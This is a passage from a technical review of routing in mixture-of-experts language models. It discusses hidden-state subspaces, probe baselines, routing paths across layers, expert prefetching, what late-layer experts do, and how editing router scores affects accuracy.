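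An editing method gives better evidence that the part of the hidden state that does not affect one router's scores can affect later routing. *RARE* (2026) changes a model's hidden state only in directions that leave the router's scores at the edited layer unchanged. The scores of later routers still drift, and at each layer it protects, the method has to again remove the part of the change that would affect that layer's scores.

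Ye and colleagues also compared each part with its counterpart one layer up. The cosine similarity of the unreadable parts settles at 0.75 to 0.90, while that of the readable parts is much lower. They describe this as the control signal rotating across layers. In the two-dimensional example, the readable part turns 90 degrees, from (1.2, 1.6) at the first layer to (0.8, −0.6) at the second, although the hidden state has not changed. So the rotation may come largely from differences between the weights of successive routers, and a low similarity does not show that the hidden state has changed.

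In all six models, language, token identity and position in the text are easier to recover from the unreadable part than from the readable part. The gap is largest in the middle layers and narrows near the input and the output. The unreadable part may hold more of this information overall because it is wider, but width cannot explain why the gap changes with depth, since the number of readable directions hardly varies between layers. The larger gap in the middle layers agrees with the multilingual studies, which found that expert selections carry the least information about language there.

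Router weights tend to be largest in the dimensions where the hidden state has its largest values, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A probe that saw only the 2% of dimensions with the largest values correctly predicted the top expert 31 to 78% of the time, depending on the model and layer. A probe can show only that these few dimensions are enough to predict the router's choice, though Ye and colleagues take the result as proof that they are enough to drive it.

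### Is 35% "almost no information"?

A uniform guess would be right 3.1% of the time with 32 experts and 0.8% with 128, so 35% accuracy is 11 to 45 times better than chance. Ye and colleagues still write that the readable part holds "almost no information" about the next layer's choice.

Uneven use of experts raises the proper baseline, because always guessing the most popular expert is then right more often. Control probes given a random 2% of dimensions scored between 1 and 6%. A probe with useless inputs would normally predict the most common expert, so the baseline for the single top expert is probably not far above 6%.

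Always guessing the most-used experts can predict selections much better than chance. In *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B on four kinds of text. Within each kind, the eight most-used experts at a layer made up 34 to 42% of all selections. Guessing those eight every time would therefore identify 34 to 42% of the experts used, compared with 6% for eight random experts. The generalist experts that Wang, Xu and colleagues identified dominate at every depth, so this problem affects every layer.

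Fano's inequality converts accuracy into a minimum number of bits. If a probe names the right one of E equally used experts with accuracy a, its input carries at least

$$\log_2 E - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(E-1)$$

bits about the choice, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. At 35% accuracy the minimum is 0.85 bits out of 5 for 32 experts, and 1.5 bits out of 7 for 128. At 70% it is 2.6 and 4.0 bits. Uneven use would lower all four figures. Even so, the phrase is too strong: the readable part predicts the next choice about half as often as the unreadable part does, which is a long way from not predicting it.

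### What a sequence of choices reveals

Knowing one expert that a token was routed to reveals only a little about the token, because each expert serves several unrelated purposes. *RouterInterp* took the 20 features of the hidden state that best predict each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. They formed an average of 11.3 clusters per expert at layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert with a single subject would have one cluster, and randomly chosen features would form about 16.6.

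Several expert choices in a row can be much more specific than a single choice. If one expert handles punctuation, medicine and French verbs, and an expert at the next layer handles medicine, dates and brackets, a token routed to both is probably medical.

Ye and colleagues tested this on about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish by grouping tokens that had the same top expert at every layer from 8 to 16 in GPT-OSS-20B. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat), and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. The three uses of the colon also take different paths through Qwen3-30B-A3B.

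To find the source of these groups, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each of the nine layers, using the readable part, the unreadable part and the whole hidden state in turn. They then grouped tokens that had the same cluster assignments at all nine layers and counted the different tokens in samples of ten. The count was 4.3 for the readable part, 1.1 for the unreadable part and 1.4 for the whole state. The readable part's groups bring together different words with a similar function, while the other groups mostly repeat one word. At least 95% of the groups of each kind passed an automated check for interpretability, so the readable part's groups are not unusual in being coherent.

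Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, found similar groups in models they trained, with some paths used mainly for punctuation and others for personal names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. They also report that tokens use only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths through 24 layers of 16 experts, but their sample of 7.18 million tokens was too small to cover more. In the model with ordinary separate routers, those tokens took 6.26 million different paths, so most paths occurred once. Their entropy estimate of 22.2 bits is close to the maximum of 22.8 bits for a sample of this size, and more tokens would probably raise it. Ye and colleagues' paths are shorter, but there are still about 35 trillion possible paths (32⁹). They describe their examples as representative of thousands of groups, which could leave most of the ten million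 tokens outside any group.

A path of nine expert choices carries more information than a single choice. If routing had settled into the same groups of tokens at every layer, with only the expert numbers changing, the other eight choices would add no information. Successive layers must therefore sort tokens at least partly by different properties.

### How groups persist while the readable direction turns

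Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the grouping of tokens carries over from one layer to the next. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they counted the tokens that went through expert i at the first and expert j at the second, then renumbered the second layer's experts so that as many tokens as possible kept their number. After this relabelling, the top expert was the same at both layers for 62% of tokens, averaged over all pairs, compared with about 6% by chance if all 16 experts were used equally. The architecture doesn't enforce this agreement. Their informal derivation treats neighbouring choices as independent when layers have separate routers, which the 62% contradicts.

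Routers at different layers can use different directions and still group tokens the same way. Suppose three tokens have the readable states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) at one layer, and (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) at the next. Each token's state has rotated by 90 degrees, so its cosine similarity with its earlier state is zero, but the distances between the tokens are unchanged. If the router's weights have rotated in the same way, tokens that shared experts at the first layer still share experts at the next.

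Labzin and colleagues looked for this pattern in four models: Granite, OLMoE, Phi-tiny and an IBM research model with shared experts. For each layer, they described the readable part of a token's state with r numbers, one per readable direction. These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating the axes and the router's weights together leaves the scores unchanged. The axes can therefore differ between layers for no functional reason, so comparing the numbers directly would be misleading.

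They removed this freedom with generalised Procrustes analysis. Let X_ℓ hold the centred and rescaled states of many tokens at layer ℓ, one token per row. The method finds a rotation Q_ℓ for every layer and a common template M that minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert X_\ell Q_\ell - M \rVert^2 .$$

Rotations preserve distances between tokens, so the method can line up two layers only as far as their tokens are already arranged alike. Labzin and colleagues then fitted one linear rule to all pairs of neighbouring layers,

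$$\hat z_{\ell+1} = A z_\ell + b,$$

where z is a token's aligned state and the hat marks a prediction. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the next state that each prediction explains on new text.

| Model | One rule, axes not aligned | State assumed unchanged, aligned | One rule, aligned | Separate rule for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
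| OLMoE | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

A single rule reaches 79 to 90% of what separate rules achieve. Random rotations did not help, and alignment did almost nothing when the researchers shuffled which token was which. In Granite, OLMoE and Phi-tiny, the best simple guess after alignment is that the token stays where it was, and this guess accounts for more than half of the explained variation without any rule.

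The shared rule saves fewer parameters than Labzin and colleagues' count suggests. For OLMoE, they count about 4,000 parameters for the shared rule and 60,500 for the separate ones, but the first figure leaves out the rotations. Each rotation in 63 dimensions has 1,953 free parameters. One layer can serve as the reference, so the shared rule needs fifteen rotations, which bring its total to about 33,000.

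A rule that fits the routing states well may still predict the wrong experts. When Labzin and colleagues kept only two dimensions of OLMoE's routing state, the rule explained 70% of the variation but recovered only 32% of the selected experts. With all 63 dimensions, it explained 49% of the variation and recovered 70% of the experts. Choosing eight of the 64 experts at random would recover 12.5%.

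In a substitution test, the researchers replaced the routing states at several consecutive layers with predicted ones and measured the rise in the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token). At layers 9 to 13 of Granite, the loss rose by 0.007 with the aligned rule, 0.014 when the state was assumed not to change, and 0.112 with the same kind of rule without alignment. A rise of 0.007 makes the correct token about 0.7% less probable on average, so the aligned rule's predictions were nearly good enough to use for routing over these layers.

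Over a longer stretch, layers 22 to 31 of Phi-tiny, replacing the states with the fitted rule's predictions raised the loss by 0.30, which multiplies perplexity by 1.35. Assuming the state stayed unchanged was slightly worse, raising the loss by 0.32. In the IBM model, the fitted rule did not reliably beat that assumption. Sharing or averaging router weights between layers badly damaged the models, which confirms that similar grouping does not make the routers interchangeable. Labzin and colleagues therefore claim only that routing states carry over locally.

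Separately trained routers group tokens alike, according to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, because any router must give similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states. Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so tokens that are close together at one layer usually stay close at the next, and the next router tends to group them together whatever direction in the hidden state it uses. Tokens that are far apart may be separated by one router but not by the next, so a token's path through several layers can be more specific than its expert choice at any single layer.

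### Predictability depends on what the predictor sees

A predictor that sees only earlier expert selections has much less information than one that reads the hidden state. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the mutual information between selections at every pair of layers in GPT-OSS-20B. Selections in layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information with one another. Selections around layer 11, in the middle of the network, share less with those in both early and late layers.

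If routing settled in the middle layers, one might expect a middle layer's selections to be especially informative about later ones. These rough estimates suggest the opposite, though a layer whose selections vary less would score low for that reason alone.

*LayerScope* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the first, middle and last layers of Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Expert choices at neighbouring layers were more strongly correlated near the input and output, while the hidden states of neighbouring layers were most alike in the middle. Accordingly, predictions from the hidden state worked best in the middle layers, and predictions from tokens and earlier choices worked best near the input and output. Whether a model's routing becomes predictable in the middle layers therefore depends on the predictor's input.

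### Which earlier components drive later routing?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, trace a router's scores back to the components that produced them. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the score of an expert with router row g splits into a sum if one holds the normalisation factor fixed:

$$g\cdot h = g\cdot x_0 + \sum_c g\cdot a_c + \sum_c g\cdot m_c ,$$

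where x₀ is the embedding, a_c the attention output of layer c and m_c the output of its experts, all after normalisation. A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score does not affect the choice. Li and colleagues therefore measure influence by the variance of a component's contributions across experts. Contributions of 1, 1 and 1 have a variance of zero, and contributions of 2, 0 and −2 have a variance of 2.67.

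In OLMoE, the embedding affects the first two routers most, and its influence then fades quickly. Attention outputs influence the first four routers more than expert outputs do, but the reverse is true for most later routers. MoE layers 1 and 4 stand out because they affect routers far above them. Most of that influence comes from expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4, whose effects peak around layer 6 and again near layer 10. The influence of expert 30 in layer 2 keeps growing up to the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert in layer 2 has the strongest effect on nearly every later router.

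Li and colleagues tested the two OLMoE experts by ablation. Deleting the output of expert 9 in layer 1 removed the long-range influence of both layers, so the expert in layer 4 depends on expert 9. Deleting the output of expert 14 in layer 4 left only a faint trace of layer 1's influence, so the two experts apparently have to act together.

The measure cannot show whether this apparent early control of late routing is related to the task. Li and colleagues compute the variance across experts for each token and then average it. A component that contributed 2, 0 and −2 for every token in every text would score as highly influential even though its contributions did not depend on the token. The influence of the dominant experts might be partly constant in this way, because the pattern was nearly the same on mathematics problems as on general web text. Measuring how each contribution varies between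 inputs would separate constant effects from those that depend on the input.

The method also counts only direct contributions. If an attention layer in the middle of the model copies something an early expert wrote, the method attributes it to the attention layer, so it can understate the role of early layers.

### Why a predictable choice has not yet been made

Some systems predict expert choices in order to save time. When a model's experts do not all fit in fast memory, the system can start loading the likely ones before the router has chosen. *MoE-CORE* (2026) does this by applying the next layer's router to the current hidden state:

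$$\hat r_{\ell+1} = R_{\ell+1}(h_\ell) \quad\text{as a stand-in for}\quad r_{\ell+1} = R_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1}).$$

The state at an earlier layer differs from the state at a later one by whatever the model adds in between. Si and colleagues report that predicting one layer ahead identified 64.7% of the experts later selected in Kimi-K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts per layer. Random guessing would identify 1.8%. A fairer baseline is to repeat the experts that the same layer used for the previous token, which would identify 32 to 36%.

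In *SpecPrefetch* (2026), the prediction determines only which experts to load early. The original router still selects the experts, so a wrong prediction causes a delay but doesn't change the output. *Millie 2* (2026), a system for running a large model on phones, predicts a layer's experts before the preceding layer's experts have run. Its router later scores the experts again from the updated state, but it can select only from those already in memory, so a wrong prediction can change the output. An expert that the predictor missed can still run if it happens to be in memory.

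Yu and colleagues argue that expert choices are predictable in principle because a layer's state and routing determine the next layer's selection. This holds only if the state includes all tokens, since attention mixes them before the next router acts. Predictability also doesn't show that the model has already made a choice. In a deterministic model, the input text determines every selection before the first layer runs, when the model has not yet chosen any experts. *MoE-GPS* (2025) trains predictors that guess the experts at every layer of Mixtral from token embeddings alone.

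In the two-dimensional example, applying the next router early to h = (2, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1, which favour its first expert. Suppose the expert selected at the current layer adds (−1, 1). The state becomes (1, 2), the scores become −0.4 and 0.4, and the router selects its second expert. If the current layer treats all similar tokens this way, a trained probe will learn to answer "second expert" and will be right every time. It is right because it has learned what the current layer usually does. Without that layer's contribution, the router would select its first expert.

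A trained probe can therefore succeed by learning to predict what later layers will compute, as Ye and colleagues' probes may do. *MoE-CORE* applies the real router early, which involves no such learning, so it succeeds only if the current state already favours the right experts and the layers in between do not overturn that ranking.

A later expert choice has already been made only if it would survive changes to the computation in between. Labzin and colleagues' stability bound guarantees that it survives if that computation moves every score by less than half the gap at the cut-off. In OLMoE, choices did not survive when Li and colleagues set the contribution of expert 9 in layer 1 to zero. The ranking of the experts normally selected at layers 5, 10 and 15 shifted far more than when any other expert in layer 1 was ablated. Those choices therefore depended on expert 9's output, even if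 a predictor could guess them well from the input.

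## What do experts in the late layers do?

A flat information curve shows how much information the late expert selections carry about a label, but not what the late experts do. At least four explanations are consistent with a plateau, and several could be partly true at once.

| Reading | What happens in the late layers | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Experts carry out a task that earlier layers have already chosen | Narrow operations that suit the task; changing the selection makes the model worse at the task but doesn't switch it to another |
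| Word choice | Routers go on choosing, but between possible next words and no longer between tasks | Selections that follow the next word and reveal the task only through its typical words |
| Redundancy | Many experts could do the same job | Experts with similar outputs; little damage when one replaces another |
| Hidden form | Selections go on gaining information about the task, in a form the usual probes miss | A rising curve once a better measure replaces the flat one |

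### Late experts promote narrow groups of words

*The Expert Strikes Back* scores each expert twice, once by the tokens it receives and once by the words it promotes. To find the promoted words, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the unembedding matrix. The model normally uses this matrix to turn the final hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar words. With 5,000 clusters, one contains "bee" and "honey" and another contains "ghost" and "vampire".

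Let P(c) be the share of an expert's words that fall in cluster c, and Q(c) the average of these shares over all experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, in bits:

$$S = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

An expert scores 0 if it matches its layer's average and 1 if it shares no cluster with that average. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the score for received tokens rises in the early and middle layers, while the score for promoted words rises steeply in the late layers and reaches about 0.4. The paper concludes that late experts perform narrow operations, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), rather than cover broad subjects.

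A score of 0.4 is less narrow than it may sound. Suppose an expert promotes words only from clusters that make up a share q of the layer's promoted words, in the same proportions as the layer. Its score is then

$$S = \tfrac12\left[\,1 - q + \log_2\frac{2}{1+q} + q\log_2\frac{2q}{1+q}\right],$$

which is 0.40 at q = 0.4 and 0.96 at q = 0.01. An expert that scores 0.4 could therefore still use 40% of the layer's range. Noise in the logit lens may also lower the scores, so the experts could be narrower than this.

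The scores are highest with 5,000 clusters, which the paper treats as strong evidence for narrow operations. Part of the gap between these scores and those with fewer clusters is built into the measure, because merging clusters can never increase the divergence. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction. Some of the steep rise near the output may come from the logit lens becoming more accurate, since it works poorly in early layers, where hidden states are still far from the output vocabulary.

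Three case studies show how the two scores can differ for the same expert. Each cell gives the score with 10 clusters and then with 5,000.

| Expert in OLMoE | Role according to the label | Tokens received | Words promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Parts of Asian and African names | 0.112, 0.176 | 0.033, 0.130 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Rules and terms of role-playing games | 0.028, 0.102 | 0.106, 0.417 |
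| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012, 0.065 | 0.049, 0.349 |

Expert 59 mostly receives words such as "and" and "of" in passages about games, and promotes words such as "raid" and "spell". Expert 17, in the last layer, receives variables, commands and punctuation from mathematical text and promotes closing braces. Of the three experts, the middle-layer one is the most selective in what it receives and the least selective in what it promotes.

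Some late experts are broader than this. A language model gave expert 10 in layer 15 the label of predicting verbs of achievement. A second model using that label identified only a tenth of the expert's examples, because the expert also responds before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Most experts had accurate labels, with F1 scores above 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For ten experts at each of layers 4, 9 and 14, they used sentences that should activate the expert, such as one about "the elephant in the room", where the expert should respond at "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert was selected. On sentences written for other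 experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, although a randomly chosen expert would be left out 87.5% of the time. The useful result is that the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for it but usually left it out on the others.

Narrow experts in the late layers are consistent with the idea that these layers carry out the task, since closing brackets is part of writing LaTeX. They are equally consistent with the idea that these layers determine word choice, because routing to the expert that promotes a closing brace is a choice between words. They are evidence against the strongest form of redundancy, in which all experts would produce much the same output.

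For the hidden-form reading, they show that some measures can miss an expert's role. The tokens routed to expert 17 barely differ from those routed to its neighbours. Zhuo and colleagues give a similar example from layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where expert 72 drives a feature that responds only to the "<=" in the loop condition of a binary search. The tokens routed to that expert are mostly function words. A probe on expert selections could still detect either role if the router selects these experts mainly in mathematical text or code, so the two examples show a weakness in token counts more than in probes.

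### Late routers follow the next word

If late routers choose between words, expert selections should depend on the word the model is about to produce. *OLMoE* tested this with a measure called vocabulary specialisation. For a word x and an expert E, it is

$$V(E,x) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } x \text{ routed to } E}{\text{all occurrences of } x},$$

where x can be either the word just read or the word the model predicts next. If the model is about to predict "which" at 200 positions and the router sends 150 of them to one expert, the value for that expert is 75%.

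In OLMoE-1B-7B, experts in later layers specialise more by the predicted word than by the input word. This is the most direct support for the idea that late experts help choose the next word. Routing also differs by language again near the output, which is consistent with this idea because Chinese and English output need different words.

A router can select experts by the predicted word only if the hidden state it receives already favours that word. The selected expert may then strengthen a prediction that is already nearly formed, which would be closer to execution. Words and subjects are also hard to separate. At layer 7, for example, an expert that receives "God" and "Holy" also handles positions where the next word is "Jesus" or "Lord".

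Zhuo and colleagues' labels for layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that experts still divide partly by subject about two thirds of the way through the model. Of the layer's 128 experts, 28 deal with computing, 20 with mathematics and reasoning, and 36 with form, such as punctuation, language and identifiers. For one computing expert, 86.7% of sampled features concern Java, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from other experts. If late routers distinguish only between words, this division by subject should weaken closer to the output, but Zhuo and colleagues labelled only layer 30.

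### How sharply do late routers choose?

If late experts were interchangeable, one might expect the router to spread its scores over many of them. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* found this pattern in a small model with eight layers of 1,024 experts. The model's unusual router places the token and all the experts in a shared space and selects the experts whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the token's.

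The paper measures how unevenly the model uses its experts with the Gini coefficient. If uₑ is the use of expert e and n the number of experts,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{e}\sum_{f}|u_e-u_f|}{2n\sum_e u_e}.$$

Equal use gives 0. Four experts with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 3.6 / 8 = 0.45.

| Measure | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of expert use | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Mean of the highest routing probability | 0.29 | 0.09 |

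The Gini coefficient measures use over the whole dataset, so its fall shows only that experts in the last layer are used more evenly overall. The lower maximum probability means that the leading expert stands out less in each single choice. Late routing has an entropy of 4.92 nats out of a possible 6.93, which is equivalent to an even choice among about 137 of the 1,024 experts (e^4.92 ≈ 137), although the paper describes it as nearly uniform.

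The same model also shows why a spread-out choice is poor evidence of redundancy. Its last two layers contain the experts with the most specific meanings. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes "Moreover" and "Furthermore". A router may give several experts similar scores because the token could use any of their different contributions. This supports word choice more than redundancy as the explanation, although the model has fewer than 90 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia text.

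Larger models differ in how routing concentration changes with depth. It increases in the models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied, but Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, report that it peaks in the middle layers. In the 40-layer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the gap between the two highest routing weights was about 0.024 near layer 20 and 0.006 at layer 37. Routing entropy in the late layers was 5.30 to 5.35 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 200 to 211 of 256 experts.

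They suggest that this diffuse routing may make late experts easier to replace. They refer to the weight of the "most-routed expert" in a layer, which suggests that at least some of the figures are averages over many tokens. Such averages can look diffuse even when each token's weight is concentrated on one expert. For example, if half the tokens go only to expert 1 and half only to expert 2, the average weight is split evenly between them. So these figures don't establish that the late routers spread their weight across many experts for individual tokens.

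### Can one expert stand in for the others?

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, argue that one of the experts a layer selects contributes most of their combined output. In DeepSeekMoE, which selects six of 64 routed experts per token, they compared the output of the highest-weighted expert with the combined output of all six, after adding the residual stream to both. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers, and perplexity rose by only about 5% when the model used a single routed expert.

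The cosine is weak evidence because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose that stream has length r, and the top expert and the full set add vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to it and to each other. The two expert outputs then have nothing in common, but the cosine of the sums is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2+1},$$

which is 0.95 once the residual stream is 4.4 times as long as the additions. The perplexity result does not have this flaw. It may still owe something to DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts, which can supply part of what the missing experts would have added.

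A study of three older models makes this more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, asked the models for facts, such as the capital of Canada, and varied the number of experts in use. They measured how often the right answer was among the model's ten most probable next tokens.

| Model | Experts in use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and top four (normal) | 0.85 |
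| | Shared and first choice | 0.82 |
| | Shared and second choice only | 0.04 |
| | Shared only | 0.03 |
| | First choice only | 0 |
| Mixtral | Top two (normal) | 0.90 |
| | First choice only | 0.86 |
| OLMoE | One | 0.15–0.19 |
| | Three | 0.81 |
| | Four | 0.83 |

One routed expert is nearly enough in Mixtral, and in Qwen1.5-MoE if the shared experts keep running. OLMoE has no shared experts and needs about three. Replacing the router's first choice with its second lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.04, which is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that experts are interchangeable. But these tests changed the whole network, and the high cosines in *MoE Lens* also appeared at all depths, so neither study can show whether late layers are more redundant than early ones.

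*Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?* (2026) averages the similarity of every pair of experts in each layer and finds that, in Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-MoE, experts in later layers are generally more similar to each other. The similarity scale is relative to the other layers of the same model, so experts in even the most redundant layer could still differ a great deal.

Zhuo and colleagues report results for Qwen3-30B-A3B that suggest the opposite. They count an expert as dominant for an output feature if it supplies at least a fifth of that feature's activation on average.

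| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with one or two dominant experts | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Pairs of experts with no dominated feature in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.05 | 25 of 8,128 | 20 of 8,128 | 46 of 8,128 |
| Highest Jaccard similarity of any pair | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.317 |

A few pairs of experts overlap more at layer 46, near the output, but the typical pair shares almost nothing at any of the three depths. This is good evidence against widespread duplication in this model's late layers, but it is not conclusive, because a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several and make two similar experts appear to dominate different features. It also does not show whether another expert could take over if one were missing. Masking experiments test this, but their results conflict. Sharma and colleagues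 found that masking did the least harm in the late layers of their model, while *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) found that it did the most harm in the last layer of those tested in OLMoE.

### Late experts add most to factual answers

Li, Wang and colleagues also measured where experts raise the probability of the right answer. With u as the residual stream before an expert's contribution v, their score is

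$$I(v) = \log p(\text{answer}\mid u+v) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid u).$$

A contribution that raises the answer's probability from 10% to 20% scores log 2, or 0.69. The gains in the 24-layer Qwen1.5-MoE were distributed as follows.

| Layers | Share of the total gain | Average share per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 14–19 | 43.5% | 7.3% |
| 20–24 | 50.4% | 10.1% |

The gains were centred at about 85% of the model's depth in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE and at 83% in Mixtral. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that middle layers select the relevant specialists and late layers refine the answer.

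The large gain in the late layers is evidence against one kind of redundancy, in which those layers contribute little. It doesn't show that the early layers contribute little, because the score counts a contribution only if the answer can already be read from the hidden state as an output word. An early expert might identify "Canada" as a country without making "Ottawa" any more probable at that point. Dense models, which have no experts to select, also had their largest gains late, at 78% to 90% of their depth. The late gain may therefore be a general feature of transformers, and it is weak evidence about routing.

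The experts involved still differ by type of question. For each relation, Li, Wang and colleagues took the 100 most important neurons and listed the five experts that contained the most of them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, expert 59 of layer 20 appears in the lists for birthplaces, capitals and national languages, but not for the colour of fruit or the category of an object. If the relation counts as the task, late experts still differ between at least some tasks. This could reflect execution, because different kinds of fact need different specialists, or word choice, because place names and colours are different words.

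### What description alone cannot separate

A late router's choice of expert can carry information about the task even if it depends only on the next word. Suppose the router sends positions before a closing bracket to expert 1 and all others to expert 2, whatever the task. If the next word is a closing bracket at 50% of positions in LaTeX and 10% in stories, and the two kinds of text are equally common, the choice of expert carries 0.15 bits of information about the kind of text. It does so only because closing brackets are more common in LaTeX.

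To remove this effect, one can compute the information separately for each next word w and average the results:

$$I(S;Y\mid W) = \sum_w p(w)\, I(S;Y\mid W=w).$$

In the example, this figure is zero. If it stayed above zero in the late layers of a real model, the routers would be responding to something about the task beyond the next word, so word choice could not be the whole explanation. If it fell to zero, execution and word choice would both remain possible explanations. The studies discussed here do not report this figure.

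Routing alone does not show whether a late expert changes the model's choice of token or only reinforces a choice already made. Suppose expert 17 always adds 1 to the score of a closing brace. In one input, the brace enters the layer with a score of 2 and its closest competitor, a plus sign, with 1. In another, the brace has 2 and the plus sign has 2.5. The router selects the same expert both times, but the expert moves the brace into the lead only in the second input. The scores before the expert runs would reveal this difference, but later layers might still reverse the lead. Testing whether the expert changes the final output therefore requires removing its contribution and checking which token the model produces.

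Redundancy needs a similar test, because experts with different outputs may still have the same effect after later layers process them. A better probe could confirm the hidden-form reading without any intervention, but no number of failed probes could rule it out. Removing expert 17 would test only its effect on the next word, whereas a test of execution has to check whether the model switches to another task.

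## What happens when expert selection is changed at a given depth?

Raising the scores of the right experts in the middle layers can improve accuracy by one to three points, but extending the edit to earlier or later layers usually removes the gain. Results for the late layers conflict, largely because researchers made different kinds of edits and measured different outcomes.

### Why a readable signal may not be used

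Suppose a router sends every code token to expert 1 and every story token to expert 2, but the two experts have learned the same function. The choice of expert then predicts the kind of text perfectly, yet swapping the experts would not change the output. If a router instead picks an expert equally often for all kinds of text, that choice carries no information about the task, but removing the expert could still ruin the output.

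Engmann and colleagues tested whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert in OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They computed four statistics for each expert, including how often the router selects it and how large its output is. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the selected expert that ranked highest on one statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the rise in loss. They did this for each statistic at five layers of each model, making 60 comparisons. By their criterion, which corrects for multiple tests, no statistic reliably predicted which removal would raise the loss more at any of these layers.

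### How to force an expert in or out

Most of these experiments change the router logits before the router picks the top k. To block an expert, researchers set its logit to a very large negative number, and the next expert in the ranking takes its place. To force an expert in, they raise its logit just above the current maximum. A softer edit adds a multiple of the spread,

$$z'_e = z_e + \lambda\, s(z),$$

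where s(z) is the standard deviation of all the logits for that token. Engmann and colleagues instead leave the selection alone and replace the expert's output with zero, so no other expert takes its place.

Take the earlier example of a router with logits 2, 0, 1 and −1 that selects two of four experts.

| Edit | Logits after the edit | Experts that contribute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 1, −1 | 1 and 3 | 0.73, 0.27 |
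| Block expert 1 | −10⁹, 0, 1, −1 | 3 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Raise expert 2, λ = 0.5 | 2, 0.56, 1, −1 | 1 and 3 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Raise expert 2, λ = 1 | 2, 1.12, 1, −1 | 1 and 2 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| Force expert 2 in | 2, just over 2, 1, −1 | 2 and 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Set expert 1's output to zero | 2, 0, 1, −1 | 3 | 0.27 |

A soft edit changes the selection only for tokens where the expert was already close to the cut-off. Setting an expert's output to zero is harsher than blocking the expert, because the remaining expert keeps its small weight and the layer adds much less to the residual stream.

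### Promoting mathematics and medicine experts in the middle layers

Bandarkar and colleagues edited the routers in the middle layers because routing differs least between languages there. They used English text to identify mathematics and medicine experts, which the router selects more often, by a set margin, when the text is about that subject. They then raised these experts' scores, or forced the router to select them, while the models answered questions in other languages.

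| Model | Layers edited | Experts promoted: mathematics, medicine | Mathematics accuracy, 10 languages (%) | Medicine accuracy, 13 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22, 23 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12, 2 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4–19 of 24 | 9, 6 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

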